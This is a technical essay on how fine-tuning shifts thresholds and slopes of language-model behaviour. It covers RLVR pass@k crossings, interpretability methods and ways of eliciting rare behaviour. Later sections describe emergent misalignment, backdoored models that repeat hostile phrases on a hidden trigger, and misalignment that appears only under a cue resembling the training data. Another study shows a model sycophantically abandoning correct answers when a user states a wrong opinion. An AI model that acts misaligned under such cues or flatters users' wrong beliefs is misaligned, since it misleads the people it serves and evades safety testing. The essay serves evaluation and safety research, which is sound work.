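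Scoring a dose sweep by pass@k can even create an apparent threshold shift. The earlier base model has a threshold of 4 and a slope of 1, while model B has the same threshold and a slope of 2. If a prompt counts as positive when any of ten attempts shows the behaviour, the score reaches 50% when the rate per attempt is only 6.7%. The base model reaches that rate at dose 1.4 and model B at dose 2.7, so their thresholds look very different even though they are the same with one attempt. It is better to fit the curve to the rate per attempt and report pass@k separately.

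Running exactly k attempts per problem gives a noisy estimate, so researchers usually run a larger number n and count the correct ones, c. They then calculate what share of all possible groups of k attempts would contain at least one success:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With one success in ten attempts, pass@5 is 1 − 126/252, or 50%. When k equals n, there is only one possible group, so a problem counts as either solved or not. The curve is therefore noisiest at its right-hand end, and claims about what a model can and can't solve depend on that end.

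### How a mixture of problems makes curves cross

Problems in a benchmark differ in p, the success rate per attempt, and averaging over them changes the shape of the curve. Suppose a base model solves half the problems on 20% of attempts and the other half on 0.2%. It needs about 3 attempts per problem to solve an average of 25% of the problems, and about 350 to solve 75%. If fine-tuning raises the success rate on the hard half to 2%, the model still needs about 3 attempts to reach 25% but about 34 to reach 75%. The averaged curve has become much steeper on a logarithmic axis, although the curve for each problem has kept its shape.

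Problems that a model never solves lower the ceiling on the share it can solve, however many attempts it gets. Suppose the base model has a 2% chance per attempt of solving each of 90% of the problems and never solves the rest. Fine-tuning raises that chance to 20% on 70% of the problems, but the fine-tuned model never solves the other 30%.

| Attempts | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
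| 1 | 2% | 14% |
| 10 | 16% | 62% |
| 50 | 57% | 70% |
| 100 | 78% | 70% |
| 256 | 89% | 70% |

The base and fine-tuned models' curves cross at about 74 attempts. An evaluator who allows ten attempts would find the fine-tuned model far more capable, while one who allows 256 would conclude the reverse. Both results come from the same change, which made most problems easier for the model but left it unable to solve some that the base model can solve.

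A language model gives every possible answer some probability above zero, so it would eventually solve any problem with enough attempts. A problem is therefore "out of reach" only for a given number of attempts. If a model seems to have lost the ability to solve a problem, the threshold may just be above the largest k tested.

### Reinforcement learning and the base model's reach

Crossings like this one are central to a dispute about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a model learns from automatic checks of its answers. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after this training on maths, coding and visual problems, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with few attempts, but their base models usually overtook them at tens or hundreds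 of attempts. On the Minerva maths benchmark, one 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

They also followed a single GRPO training run that started from Qwen 2.5 7B and used problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level maths questions. MATH500 is a different, easier benchmark.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH test, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH test, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
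|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

In the Omni-MATH test, more than four-fifths of the gain with one attempt came in the first 150 steps, but most of the loss at 256 attempts came later. Early training therefore moved the curve to the left with little loss at 256 attempts, and longer training lowered the curve's upper end.

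The results for individual problems fit the mixture explanation. After training, more problems had success rates near 100%, fewer had low rates, and more had a rate of zero. On the 2024 AIME, a 30-question maths competition, the base model solved 23 problems and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a sample of coding problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including 19 that the base model also solved.

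Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR makes models sample correct answers more efficiently but doesn't teach them new reasoning. The first claim is well supported, but the second is less secure, partly because in some of their own results the base model doesn't overtake the trained one as attempts increase. They compared six training methods. At 256 attempts, the models trained with three of them beat the base model on the Omni-MATH test, and all six did on MATH500. The differences are small, but they don't fit the claim that base models consistently do better with many attempts.

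Their base models also received no examples in the prompt and often gave badly formatted answers. Using the same prompt for both models was right for a matched comparison, but some of the rise in single-attempt scores may therefore come from learning the format. Differences in randomness explain only part of the crossing. When the researchers raised the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's, its scores at large k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

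### Does longer or better training extend the curve?

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) replied in *ProRL* that much longer reinforcement learning finds strategies that a base model can't reach even with extensive sampling. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which shares four authors with *ProRL*, then tested the ProRL models with up to 16,384 attempts per question. Of more than 3,400 questions, the second ProRL model solved 48 that its starting model had missed and missed 175 that its starting model had solved.

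The pattern varied between tasks. On a hard graph-colouring task, the first ProRL model answered 96% of questions correctly in one attempt and its starting model 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts, which is close to a sideways shift. On a leg-counting task, the curves crossed, with ProRL ahead by 28% to 4% at one attempt but behind by 30% to 40% at 1,024. On three other tasks, ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of attempts.

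Some gains and losses would appear even if the same model were tested twice. A problem with a success rate of 1 in 8,192 has only a 63% chance of being solved at least once in 8,192 attempts, so it could easily count as solved in one run and unsolved in the next. But such random changes should produce about as many gains as losses, which makes it hard for them to explain 175 losses and only 48 gains.

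The clearest evidence that RLVR can add to a model's abilities comes from a task the base model could barely do. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) trained a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, to solve mazes. On mazes with at least five steps or two turns, the base model's score stayed at 0% up to 512 attempts. After training, the model solved about 10% of two-turn mazes. Failing 512 times on a single maze is still consistent with a success rate of about 0.5%, but a score of 0% across a whole set of mazes suggests that the true rate was much lower.

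*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) offers an explanation for why such gains can disappear from an overall score. The study tracked individual problems and found that training made some initially unsolved ones solvable, while a growing number of others were no longer solved. It also restricted training updates to problems with a particular success rate. When the updates came only from problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks. Updates from easier problems could lower pass@256, and the drop could be larger the easier the problems were.

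This suggests that the lower ceiling comes from continuing to train on problems the model can already solve, and that a fall in the average doesn't rule out new abilities. However, if the experimenter tests for new abilities on problems the base model failed in 256 attempts, a second run of the same base model would solve some of them. The trained model has to solve more of them than that second run to show new abilities.

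*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) also argues that both shrinkage and expansion can occur at different stages of training. Wu and colleagues' data partly support this, but they do not favour long training. In a run with DAPO, a reinforcement-learning method related to GRPO, gains on an olympiad benchmark fell from 13 problems at step 30 to 5 at step 300, while losses rose from 22 to 61. On two other benchmarks, the model covered slightly more problems than its starting model partway through training, but fewer at the end.

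Fine-tuning doesn't always cause the crossing. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 Math 7B on the same data with DAPO and with supervised fine-tuning. On Minerva, DAPO scored 40.8% with one attempt and supervised fine-tuning scored 36.0%. With 256 attempts, supervised fine-tuning reached 66.9%, the base model 63.2% and DAPO 55.2%. Yue and colleagues similarly found that a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning outperformed its base model at every number of attempts. Such reasoning can contain solutions the base model would rarely find.

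### Lucky guesses

Large values of k also reward guessing. Suppose a model can't solve a problem but guesses the right final answer 0.5% of the time. This hardly affects its score with one attempt, but with 256 attempts it has a 72% chance of appearing to have solved the problem.

The error probably favours base models. Wu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made final answers less varied in every comparison they reported. A model that gives many different answers has more chances to hit the right one by accident than a model that keeps repeating one wrong answer. Guessing could therefore explain some of the base models' lead at large k, even if both models understand the problem equally badly.

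Yue and colleagues checked for guessing by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the harder AIME questions, excluding those that were easy to guess, the base model had one for 5 of 6 (leaving out one unclear case) and the trained model for 4 of 6. Guessing is therefore unlikely to explain the whole crossing, although the AIME samples are tiny.

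Coding problems are less vulnerable to lucky successes, since a program can rarely pass a set of tests by luck. The curves crossed on coding problems too. For maths, an experimenter can require a valid derivation as well as the right answer, at least for problems with only one or two successes, because those determine where the upper end of the curve lies.

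## Finding where in the network the change lies

Suppose a complete sweep shows that fine-tuning halved the threshold and left the rest of the curve almost unchanged. The model may have become better at detecting the input, produce a stronger internal signal after detecting it, or need less of that signal in its later layers to produce the behaviour. Any of these changes can give nearly the same response curve, so telling them apart requires measurements inside the network.

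### One curve, several internal causes

Black and Leff (1983), in *Operational Models of Pharmacological Agonism*, described a drug's action as two stages, each of which levels off. The drug binds to receptors, and the bound receptors then drive the response. Here is a version with numbers, where x is the dose:

f = x / (x + 10)

response = gf / (gf + 0.1)

The fraction of receptors with the drug bound is f, and g is a gain, such as the number of receptors. The product gf is the signal that reaches the late stage. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

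response = gx / ((g + 0.1)x + 1)

which has a threshold of 1/(g + 0.1) and a ceiling of g/(g + 0.1). Doubling g from 1 to 2 lowers the threshold from 0.91 to 0.48 but raises the ceiling only from 91% to 95%. From outside, a gain in the middle of the system looks like a threshold shift on a logarithmic dose axis. The small rise in the ceiling is easy to miss. With 200 prompts per model at a very high dose, it would be only about 1.7 standard errors.

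The ceiling barely moves because the late stage is already close to its limit. At dose 10, the drug has bound only half the receptors, but the response is at 92% of its maximum. A stronger signal can't raise the response much further, so it mainly allows a smaller dose to produce the same response. If the late stage's constant were 10 instead of 0.1, doubling g would raise the ceiling from 9% to 17% but lower the threshold only from 9.1 to 8.3. Randáková, Nelic and Jakubík (2023) draw the same contrast between strong and weak drugs in *A critical re-evaluation of the slope factor of the operational model*. The same internal change can appear as a lower threshold in one system and a higher ceiling in another.

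Other internal changes produce almost the same curve as doubling g:

| Internal change | Output threshold | Output ceiling | Signal at dose 1 | Signal at dose 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 91% | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Early stage more sensitive (10 becomes 5) | 0.45 | 91% | 0.17 | 0.95 |
| Signal doubled (g becomes 2) | 0.48 | 95% | 0.18 | 1.82 |
| Late stage more sensitive (0.1 becomes 0.05) | 0.48 | 95% | 0.09 | 0.91 |

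Doubling the signal, g, and making the late stage twice as sensitive give the same output at every dose, because the response depends only on the ratio of g to the late stage's constant. The experimenter therefore has to measure the signal itself to distinguish them, and needs more than one dose to tell a doubled signal from a more sensitive early stage. Those two changes produce almost the same signal at dose 1, but at dose 100 the signal is 1.82 if doubled and 0.95 if the early stage is more sensitive.

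The curve's ordinary shape does not reveal that several stages lie behind it. Kenakin (2015) explains in *The mass action equation in pharmacology* that a chain of reactions can still produce the familiar single S-shaped curve, but its halfway dose no longer belongs to any one reaction. In the paper's example, the early stage reaches half its maximum at a dose of 10, and the whole system reaches half its maximum at 0.91. In a real case, the asthma drug salbutamol binds its receptor about five times less tightly when a chemical stops the receptor from joining the next protein in the chain.

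Pharmacologists deal with this by intervening in the middle of the system. For example, Randáková and colleagues mention permanently disabling some of the receptors and comparing the curves before and after. Researchers who have a language model's weights can do more because they can read and replace any internal signal. But a language model has many stages, some of which run in parallel, so the two equations only illustrate the problem.

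### Comparing a feature at matched inputs

The most direct check is to record how strongly an internal feature responds in each model at every dose. Both models should read the same fixed text, as when building steering vectors, not their own answers. The experimenter can then plot the behaviour against the feature's strength instead of the dose. If fine-tuning changed only the stages before the feature, the two models' points should fall on one curve. If it changed the later stages, the same feature strength will produce different response rates.

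Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used part of this approach in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code or wrong car-repair advice, makes it malicious on unrelated questions. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to break GPT-4o's middle-layer activations into 2.1 million features. They measured each feature's average strength on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning, then steered with each of the 1,000 features whose strength had risen most.

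The strongest of these features responds to toxic speech by morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Steering the original GPT-4o towards it produced misaligned answers, and steering the fine-tuned models away from it suppressed such answers. The layers after the feature could therefore turn its activity into misaligned behaviour even before fine-tuning. This suggests that the cause is more likely a change at or before the feature, although the later layers may also have changed.

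An average over 44 prompts doesn't show whether the feature's threshold moved or its gain rose, because either change could raise that single number per model. The steering sweeps don't distinguish the two either. As in *Thinking Leakage*, they ran forwards in the original model and backwards in the fine-tuned ones, so the two curves cover different steering strengths.

A single feature doesn't fully explain the misaligned behaviour. The fine-tuned models differed in the kinds of misaligned behaviour they showed, and none matched the pattern produced by steering with any one feature. Steering towards the toxic persona produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, though steering with a sarcasm feature could produce those errors.

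When good and bad training data were mixed in the study, the toxic persona feature was already substantially stronger with 5% bad examples, but the models still scored 0% for misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared only with 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. So a feature can change a good deal before the behaviour does, which fits a later stage that doesn't respond to weak signals. In the two-stage drug example, by contrast, the response starts to rise with the slightest signal.

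### Regressing a feature's strength in one model on the other

A feature may also seem new after fine-tuning when it has only become stronger. Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoder on text from GPT-4o's pretraining because they expected the important features to have formed there, so it could easily lack features that fine-tuning created. A crosscoder is designed to include features from both pretraining and fine-tuning. It learns one list of features from the activations of both models, and gives each feature a single strength for a given text but a separate direction in each model. Earlier work treated a feature as "chat-only" if its direction in the base model had almost zero length.

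Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that many of these features also exist in the base model. The standard crosscoder is trained with a penalty on the length of every direction, which can cause two errors. When a feature is weaker in the base model, the penalty can shrink its base direction to zero, leaving the feature in the part of the base model's activations that the crosscoder fails to reproduce. The crosscoder can also represent the base model's version of a concept with other features, which makes the chat version look unique.

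Their test, latent scaling, asks how much of the supposedly chat-only feature the base model's activations contain. Let f(x) be the feature's strength on text x and d its direction in the chat model. They look for the number β that brings βf(x)d as close as possible to a model's activations over many texts. The least-squares answer is

β = Σ f(x) (d · y(x)) / (|d|² Σ f(x)²)

where y(x) is the part of the activations under test. They calculate β for both models and divide the base value by the chat value. A ratio near 0 means that the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that it is about equally strong in both. A ratio of 0.5 would suggest that fine-tuning had roughly doubled an existing feature. The researchers ran this test twice, on the part of the activations that the crosscoder reproduced and on the error it left, because each of the two mistakes hides the feature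 in a different place.

They applied the test to Google's Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using 50 million tokens of text. The standard crosscoder had labelled 3,176 features chat-only, and most failed the test. A different kind of crosscoder, which keeps a fixed number of the most active features instead of penalising length, largely avoided both errors. Its chat-only features included ones for false statements by the user, personal questions to the model and several types of refusal.

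The false labels matter here because someone who trusted them would conclude that fine-tuning had created a new feature, when in many cases the base model already had that feature at a lower strength.

Latent scaling can't separate a gain from an offset because its formula has no intercept. Suppose a feature has strengths of 0, 1 and 2 on three texts in the base model. A gain of 2 changes these to 0, 2 and 4, and an offset of 1 changes them to 1, 2 and 3. If we regress the new strengths on the old ones and force the line through zero, the slope is 2.0 for the gain and 1.6 for the offset, so both changes look like gains. If we include an intercept, the fitted line has a slope of 2 and an intercept of 0 for the gain, and a slope of 1 and an intercept of 1 for the offset. Adding an intercept takes almost no extra work and is worthwhile for anyone interested in thresholds.

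Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a feature that chat training created from an old one that now responds to different texts. An old feature with a lower threshold would be an example of the latter, since it would respond to inputs that were previously too weak to activate it.

### Swapping activations and layers between models

Swapping activations between the two models directly tests which part of the network holds the change. The experimenter runs the base model up to some layer, then passes its activations to the fine-tuned model's remaining layers. The reverse swap combines the fine-tuned model's early layers with the base model's late ones. Later layers use the activations of every token in the text, so a full swap has to replace the activations at every token.

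In the drug example, we can cut the system just after the signal gf. If fine-tuning doubled the signal, the hybrid with the tuned early half reproduces the tuned model's curve, with a threshold of 0.48, while the hybrid with the tuned late half stays at 0.91. If fine-tuning instead made the late stage more sensitive, these results are reversed. No output curve could distinguish these two changes. If both happened, each hybrid has a threshold of 0.48 and the fully tuned system has a threshold of 0.24.

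Minder and colleagues ran one of the two hybrids, which feeds the base Gemma model's middle-layer activations into the chat model's later layers. They measured the gap between its next-word probabilities and the full chat model's, then tested how much of it closed when they added the chat version of the crosscoder's features. Adding all of them closed 59% of the gap over whole responses and 78% over the first few words, where the base and chat models differ most. With the better crosscoder, the half of the chat-leaning features most specific to the chat model closed 50% of the gap over the first few words, and the other half closed 6%.

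So the chat model's late layers depend on something that the base model's early layers don't supply. Without the reverse hybrid, we can't tell how much the late layers changed. The crosscoder also missed a lot, because over whole responses the part of the chat activations it failed to reproduce closed slightly more of the gap than the part it captured.

Another swap in the same study replaced the base activations only at the special tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. This worked as well as, or slightly better than, adding the most chat-specific half of the features. Much of chat behaviour therefore seems to depend on the activations at those few positions. This complicates the advice to give both models identical prompts, because a base model trained on raw text may never have learned what the markers mean. If the prompt includes them, the base model may get less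 of the signal for reasons largely unrelated to the behaviour under study.

Hybrids can also fail because fine-tuning adjusts all the layers together, so late layers may handle another model's activations badly even if neither half changed in a relevant way. An experimenter should check that both hybrids still write coherent text, then run the full dose sweep on all four combinations of halves. Minder and colleagues compared overall word probabilities, so their results don't give a threshold for any particular behaviour.

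### Which components carry a user's opinion

Researchers can apply the same idea to much smaller parts of a network. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another. The study used science questions that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered correctly by itself but got wrong when the user stated a wrong opinion, such as "I believe the answer is (B)".

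They ran each question with and without the opinion, then replaced one head's output in the run with the opinion by its output from the run without it. The measure of a head's effect is

(patched − opinion) / (plain − opinion)

where each term is the model's log-odds of the original answer against the user's answer. A value of 0 means that the replacement did nothing, and 1 means that it completely undid the opinion's influence.

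The effects came from two groups of heads. Some heads in the earlier layers mattered only when the prompt contained an opinion. Heads from layer 17 onwards also mattered in a control without any opinion, where the researchers swapped the letters on two of the answers, so these heads seem to retrieve whichever answer the model is going to give. Replacing the outputs of the four most important early heads cut the rate of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%. The researchers then repeated the measurements on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B:

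| | Early heads (carry the opinion) | Late heads (retrieve the answer) |
|---|---|---|
| Heads in the top ten of both models | 7 | 9 |
| Correlation of effects between the models | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Slope of tuned effects on base effects | 1.33 | 1.01 |
| Average effect of the tuned model's top ten, in the base model | 0.051 | 0.117 |
| Average effect of the same heads, in the tuned model | 0.116 | 0.118 |

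Chen and colleagues conclude that post-training left answer retrieval almost unchanged and amplified existing components that carry the user's opinion. The overlap between the heads is good evidence that these components existed before post-training, but the size of the amplification is less certain.

The 1.33 is the slope of a regression across heads, with one fixed form of prompt and no dose, so it is not the slope s of a response curve. It probably understates the change, because noise in the horizontal variable makes a regression slope too low. Dividing the slope by the correlation gives the ratio of the two models' spreads, which is about 2.0 for the early heads and 1.05 for the late ones. The averages for the top ten heads suggest a factor of 2.3, but that is probably too high, because the heads were picked for scoring best in the tuned model, which favours that model. A factor of about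 two is a reasonable estimate.

The factor of two is ambiguous because each effect is a share of the opinion's total influence in that model. Suppose one head moves the log-odds by 0.2 in both models, and the opinion moves them by 4 in the base model and by 2 in the tuned one. The head's score then doubles from 0.05 to 0.10, although the head hasn't changed. The raw log-odds would show whether this happened. The prompts also differed slightly. The opinion had the same wording in both, but the tuned model's prompt used its chat format and the base model's was plain text.

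If the early heads send twice the signal to unchanged later layers, the tuned model has an internal gain of about 2. The effect on the model's answer depends on what lies between the heads and that answer. If no stage before the heads saturates, the gain would act as an input gain on the strength of the opinion. An experimenter could test this by isolating the part of the heads' output that the opinion adds, multiplying it by 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 in each model, and fitting a curve to each model's responses. If the amplification explains the whole difference, the base model with a multiplier of 2 should behave like the tuned model with a multiplier of 1.

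The same early heads carried the opinion when the user described the answer instead of naming its letter, and when the opinion came in a second turn, with eight of the top ten heads unchanged in each case. But when the user only expressed doubt ("Are you sure?"), the overlap fell to four of ten, and some of the new heads appeared to suppress the model's original answer. If a test varies the wording from mild doubt to an outright opinion, the mechanism could therefore change partway through, and a single fitted curve would blend the two mechanisms.

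### Training thresholds and gains separately

All of these methods look for the change after an ordinary round of fine-tuning. Ghasemlou (2026), in *Dopamine*, works the other way round, with a training method called TauGate that can change only thresholds and gains. It freezes a network's weights and gives each neuron two adjustable numbers. If z is the neuron's total input and φ(z) its usual output, the new output is

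γ φ(z) / (1 + exp(−s(z − τ)))

The threshold τ sets how much input it takes to open the neuron's gate, the gain γ multiplies what comes through, and s sets how sharply the gate opens.

Ghasemlou tested this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network first learned from a mixture of upright digits and digits rotated by 45 degrees, and each method then adapted it to the rotated ones. These are the average accuracies over three runs:

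| What training could change | Upright digits | Rotated digits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.2% | 83.3% |
| Thresholds only | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Gains only | 85.0% | 84.9% |
| Thresholds and gains | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| Biases only | 85.1% | 85.2% |
| All weights | 78.3% | 88.7% |

Gains alone produced all of TauGate's improvement, and thresholds alone produced none. Threshold changes can still adapt a network, since training only the biases worked as well as training the gains. A bias is a constant added to a neuron's input, which moves the point at which the neuron starts to respond. The gate thresholds may have been hard to train in a single pass through the data. In the first layer, the versions of the network adapted to upright and to rotated digits had exactly the same strongly open gates.

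The experiment gives only weak support to the idea that either kind of change can adapt a network. The improvements are under two percentage points, about the size of the variation between runs of the unadapted network. Accuracy also rose as much on upright digits as on rotated ones, which suggests that the extra training mostly improved a network that hadn't finished learning. Training all the weights was the only method that clearly specialised the network for rotated digits, and it lowered accuracy on upright ones.

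## What the curves imply for hidden capabilities

Safety testers want to know what an AI model can do as well as what it usually does. If a behaviour almost never appears in ordinary tests, the model may be unable to produce it, or the triggers may have been too weak. Elicitation is the attempt to bring out the most that a model can do. A response curve helps with this because it covers strong triggers as well as weak ones.

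### What an evaluator can infer from each pattern

If fine-tuning shifted the curve sideways and left the ceiling unchanged, the base model could already produce the behaviour as often as the fine-tuned model, given a stronger input. Liu and Honavar's maths results come close to this, since steering made the base Qwen3 8B almost as accurate as its best trained version. An evaluator who tested only the unsteered base model would have badly underestimated what it could do.

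The same reasoning applies to safety training. If training raises the threshold for a harmful behaviour but does not change the ceiling, the fine-tuned model will still produce the behaviour when the trigger is strong enough.

A higher ceiling in the fine-tuned model is harder to interpret. Fine-tuning may have added a new ability, or the experimenter's inputs may have elicited the behaviour poorly from the base model. Bas (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered towards 50 behaviours and found that trait expression rose and then fell as the steering coefficient increased. Vectors built from more examples allowed stronger steering, so a base model that peaks at 40% with one vector might go higher with a better one. The case for a new ability gets stronger each time another kind of input fails to reproduce the behaviour in the base model, but an untried input could still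 succeed.

If the curve got steeper but the threshold stayed the same, tests at low doses give little warning, because a reassuring result may come just before a sharp rise.

### How many trials it takes to see the behaviour once

If each trial shows the behaviour with probability p, the number of trials needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

In the first example, the rates with no push at all are 1.8% for the base model, 4.7% for model A (lower threshold) and 0.03% for model B (steeper slope). The table gives the approximate number of trials at several doses:

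| Dose | Base model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 165 | 62 | 8,900 |
| 2 | 24 | 10 | 165 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Model B shows the behaviour more often than the base model at dose 6, but an evaluator who tests only at dose zero would naturally conclude that fine-tuning had almost removed it. In 1,000 trials at dose zero, the evaluator should see about 18 cases in the base model but has only a 28% chance of seeing even one in B. Raising the dose from 0 to 2 cuts the number of trials needed to find the behaviour in B by a factor of more than 50.

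When no cases appear in n trials, the rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Zero cases in 1,000 trials would therefore give an upper limit of 0.3%, which is about nine times model B's actual rate. The calculation assumes that every trial has the same chance of showing the behaviour. Running one prompt 1,000 times gives a limit for that prompt but little information about other prompts.

In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 8B to compare secret passwords in a way that always takes the same time, because an ordinary comparison can leak information through its timing. Two thousand samples from each model usually contained no failures, so the researchers couldn't tell whether fine-tuning had made failures rarer. Settling the question by direct sampling took a few hundred thousand samples.

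### Amplifying the difference between two models

An evaluator can make rare behaviours more common by exaggerating whatever fine-tuning changed. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), from a company that studies the internals of AI models, samples each token from

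amplified logits = after + α(after − before)

where "before" and "after" are the logits from before and after the training under study, and α sets the strength of the amplification. Suppose training raised the log-odds of a harmful word from −12 to −8, or from about 0.0006% to 0.03%. With α = 1, the amplified log-odds are −8 + 4 = −4, and the word appears 1.8% of the time. An answer contains many words, so these changes can build up, and a small α can have a large effect.

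Goodfire fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. On an unrelated question about a marriage, about 1 answer in 10,000 was harmful. With amplification at α = 0.3, the figure was 1 in 30. A 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer would therefore take about 90 samples instead of 30,000. In another test, a model had a backdoor that made it repeat a hostile phrase when given a hidden trigger. Without the trigger, the phrase appeared in 1 response in 5,000, and amplification raised this to 1 in 50. Anthropic has applied the idea to a commercial model. *Diff Mining* (2026) cites a section on this in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

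Amplified output may also contain behaviour that neither model would show by itself. The best check on this in Goodfire's post is a reinforcement learning run on OLMo 2 1B. Before the run, the model refused a particular harmful request in all 50,000 samples. After 5% of the run, it still refused every time, but the amplified version complied in 1 sample in 25. The fully trained model complied in 1 sample in 100 without amplification. So amplification predicted a behaviour that ordinary sampling had missed, though at four times the eventual rate. Goodfire recommends the method for detecting behaviours but warns that it overestimates how common they are.

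The direction of the amplification also matters. At dose zero, model B's log-odds are −8 and the base model's are −4. If we treat the behaviour as a single word, amplifying forwards using Goodfire's formula with α = 1 gives −12, which makes the behaviour even rarer. Amplifying backwards with α = −2 gives 0, a rate of 50%, because it exposes behaviour that training suppressed. At dose 5, training has made the behaviour more likely in B than in the base model, so forward amplification would work there. An evaluator who doesn't know the shape of the curve should try both directions at more than one dose.

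Reichherzer and colleagues amplify backwards, and then use the result to estimate the original rate. They treat the amount of amplification as a dose, measured in steps of the difference between the fine-tuned and base models. In one run of the password example, 4.5 steps beyond the base model, 124 of 1,024 samples failed. They then extrapolate down to the base model, and one step further to the fine-tuned model, with

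rate at β = rate at α × exp((β − α)s)

Here α is the dose where they sampled, β is the dose they want to know about, and s is the slope of the logarithm of the rate. They calculate s from how the probability of each failed sample changes with the dose, so one batch gives both the rate and the slope. At low rates, the logarithm of the rate nearly equals the log-odds, so the bottom of a logistic curve looks like a straight line on this scale.

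If s were 2, a rate of 12% at 4.5 steps would become about 15 in a million in the base model and 2 in a million in the fine-tuned one. Small errors in the slope grow quickly over that distance, and if s were 1.8, the base model's rate would be 2.5 times higher. In tests, 37 of the method's 41 estimates were still within a factor of three of the rate from direct sampling. To use the method, an evaluator needs the full next-token probabilities of both models, a definition of the failure in advance, and a range in which the line stays straight. The same number of steps also represents a different change in each fine-tuned model, as with the steering coefficients discussed earlier.

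### Misalignment that appears only with the right cue

Some behaviours stay rare in standard tests because the questions lack the trigger. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied the emergent misalignment that Wang and colleagues had examined in GPT-4o. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat, then asked it eight unrelated questions, such as how to make a quick buck. With up to 90% insecure code in the mixture, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned. They then added an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the training data. With only 20% insecure code, 22.3% of answers were misaligned.

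An evaluator needs about 750 trials for a 95% chance of seeing a misaligned answer when 0.4% of answers are misaligned, but only 12 when 22.3% are. The cue was either present or absent, so the results can't show a threshold or slope.

The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers even with the cue, so the fine-tuned model would have a higher ceiling on a curve for this input. But the original GPT-4o gave misaligned answers when Wang and colleagues steered it towards its "toxic persona" feature. Fine-tuning therefore most likely connected a new trigger to behaviour that the model could already produce, rather than adding new behaviour. A ceiling applies to one kind of input, and the model may exceed it on another.

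Two common remedies reduced the problem without removing it. After Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of ordinary chat, its rate of misaligned answers fell almost to zero in standard tests, but was about ten times higher, at 0.41%, with the coding cue. The other remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable or expected, to try to stop the model generalising from it. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on examples that matched Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, it gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the format of those examples. With the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" added to training, most versions rarely or never did so in ordinary tests, but they did so almost every time when the test included the same instruction.

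An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also triggered the persona at a substantial rate, although it means the opposite. A graded dose scale that ranks cues by meaning would put this instruction at the bottom, even though its similar wording made it a fairly strong trigger. It is safer to rank cues by how closely they resemble the training data, and to try several kinds of resemblance.

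The control models, GPT-4.1 trained on secure code, showed close to zero misalignment when the tests included cues of this kind, so the cues didn't produce misalignment by themselves. That control would be much weaker in a steering experiment, where the experimenter chooses which direction to push the model.

### Does steering reveal a behaviour or supply it?

The main objection to inferring hidden abilities from steering is that the vector itself may create the behaviour. If a strong enough push can make a model do almost anything, then reaching the fine-tuned model's ceiling under steering is weak evidence that the base model already had the ability.

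In an early experiment, Mack and Turner (2024, *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*) looked for steering vectors without choosing a behaviour in advance. Their method trains a vector of fixed length at an early layer to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible, without using correct answers. They trained 32 vectors on a base Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters, using a single arithmetic prompt. Seven of the vectors made the model work through the problem step by step, and one of these raised accuracy from 11% to 63% on the same task with different numbers.

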